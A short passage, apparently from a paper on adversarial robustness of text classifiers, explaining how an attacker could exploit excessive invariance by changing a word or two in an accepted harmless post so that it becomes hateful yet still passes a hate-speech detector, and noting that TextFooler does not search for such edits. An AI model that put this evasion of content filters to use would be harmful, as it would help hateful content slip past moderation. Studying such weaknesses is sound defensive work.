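An attacker may also exploit excessive invariance, for instance by changing a word or two in a harmless post that a detector accepts to make it hateful. TextFooler doesn't search for such edits, and the classifier that ignored every small edit would accept all the resulting posts.
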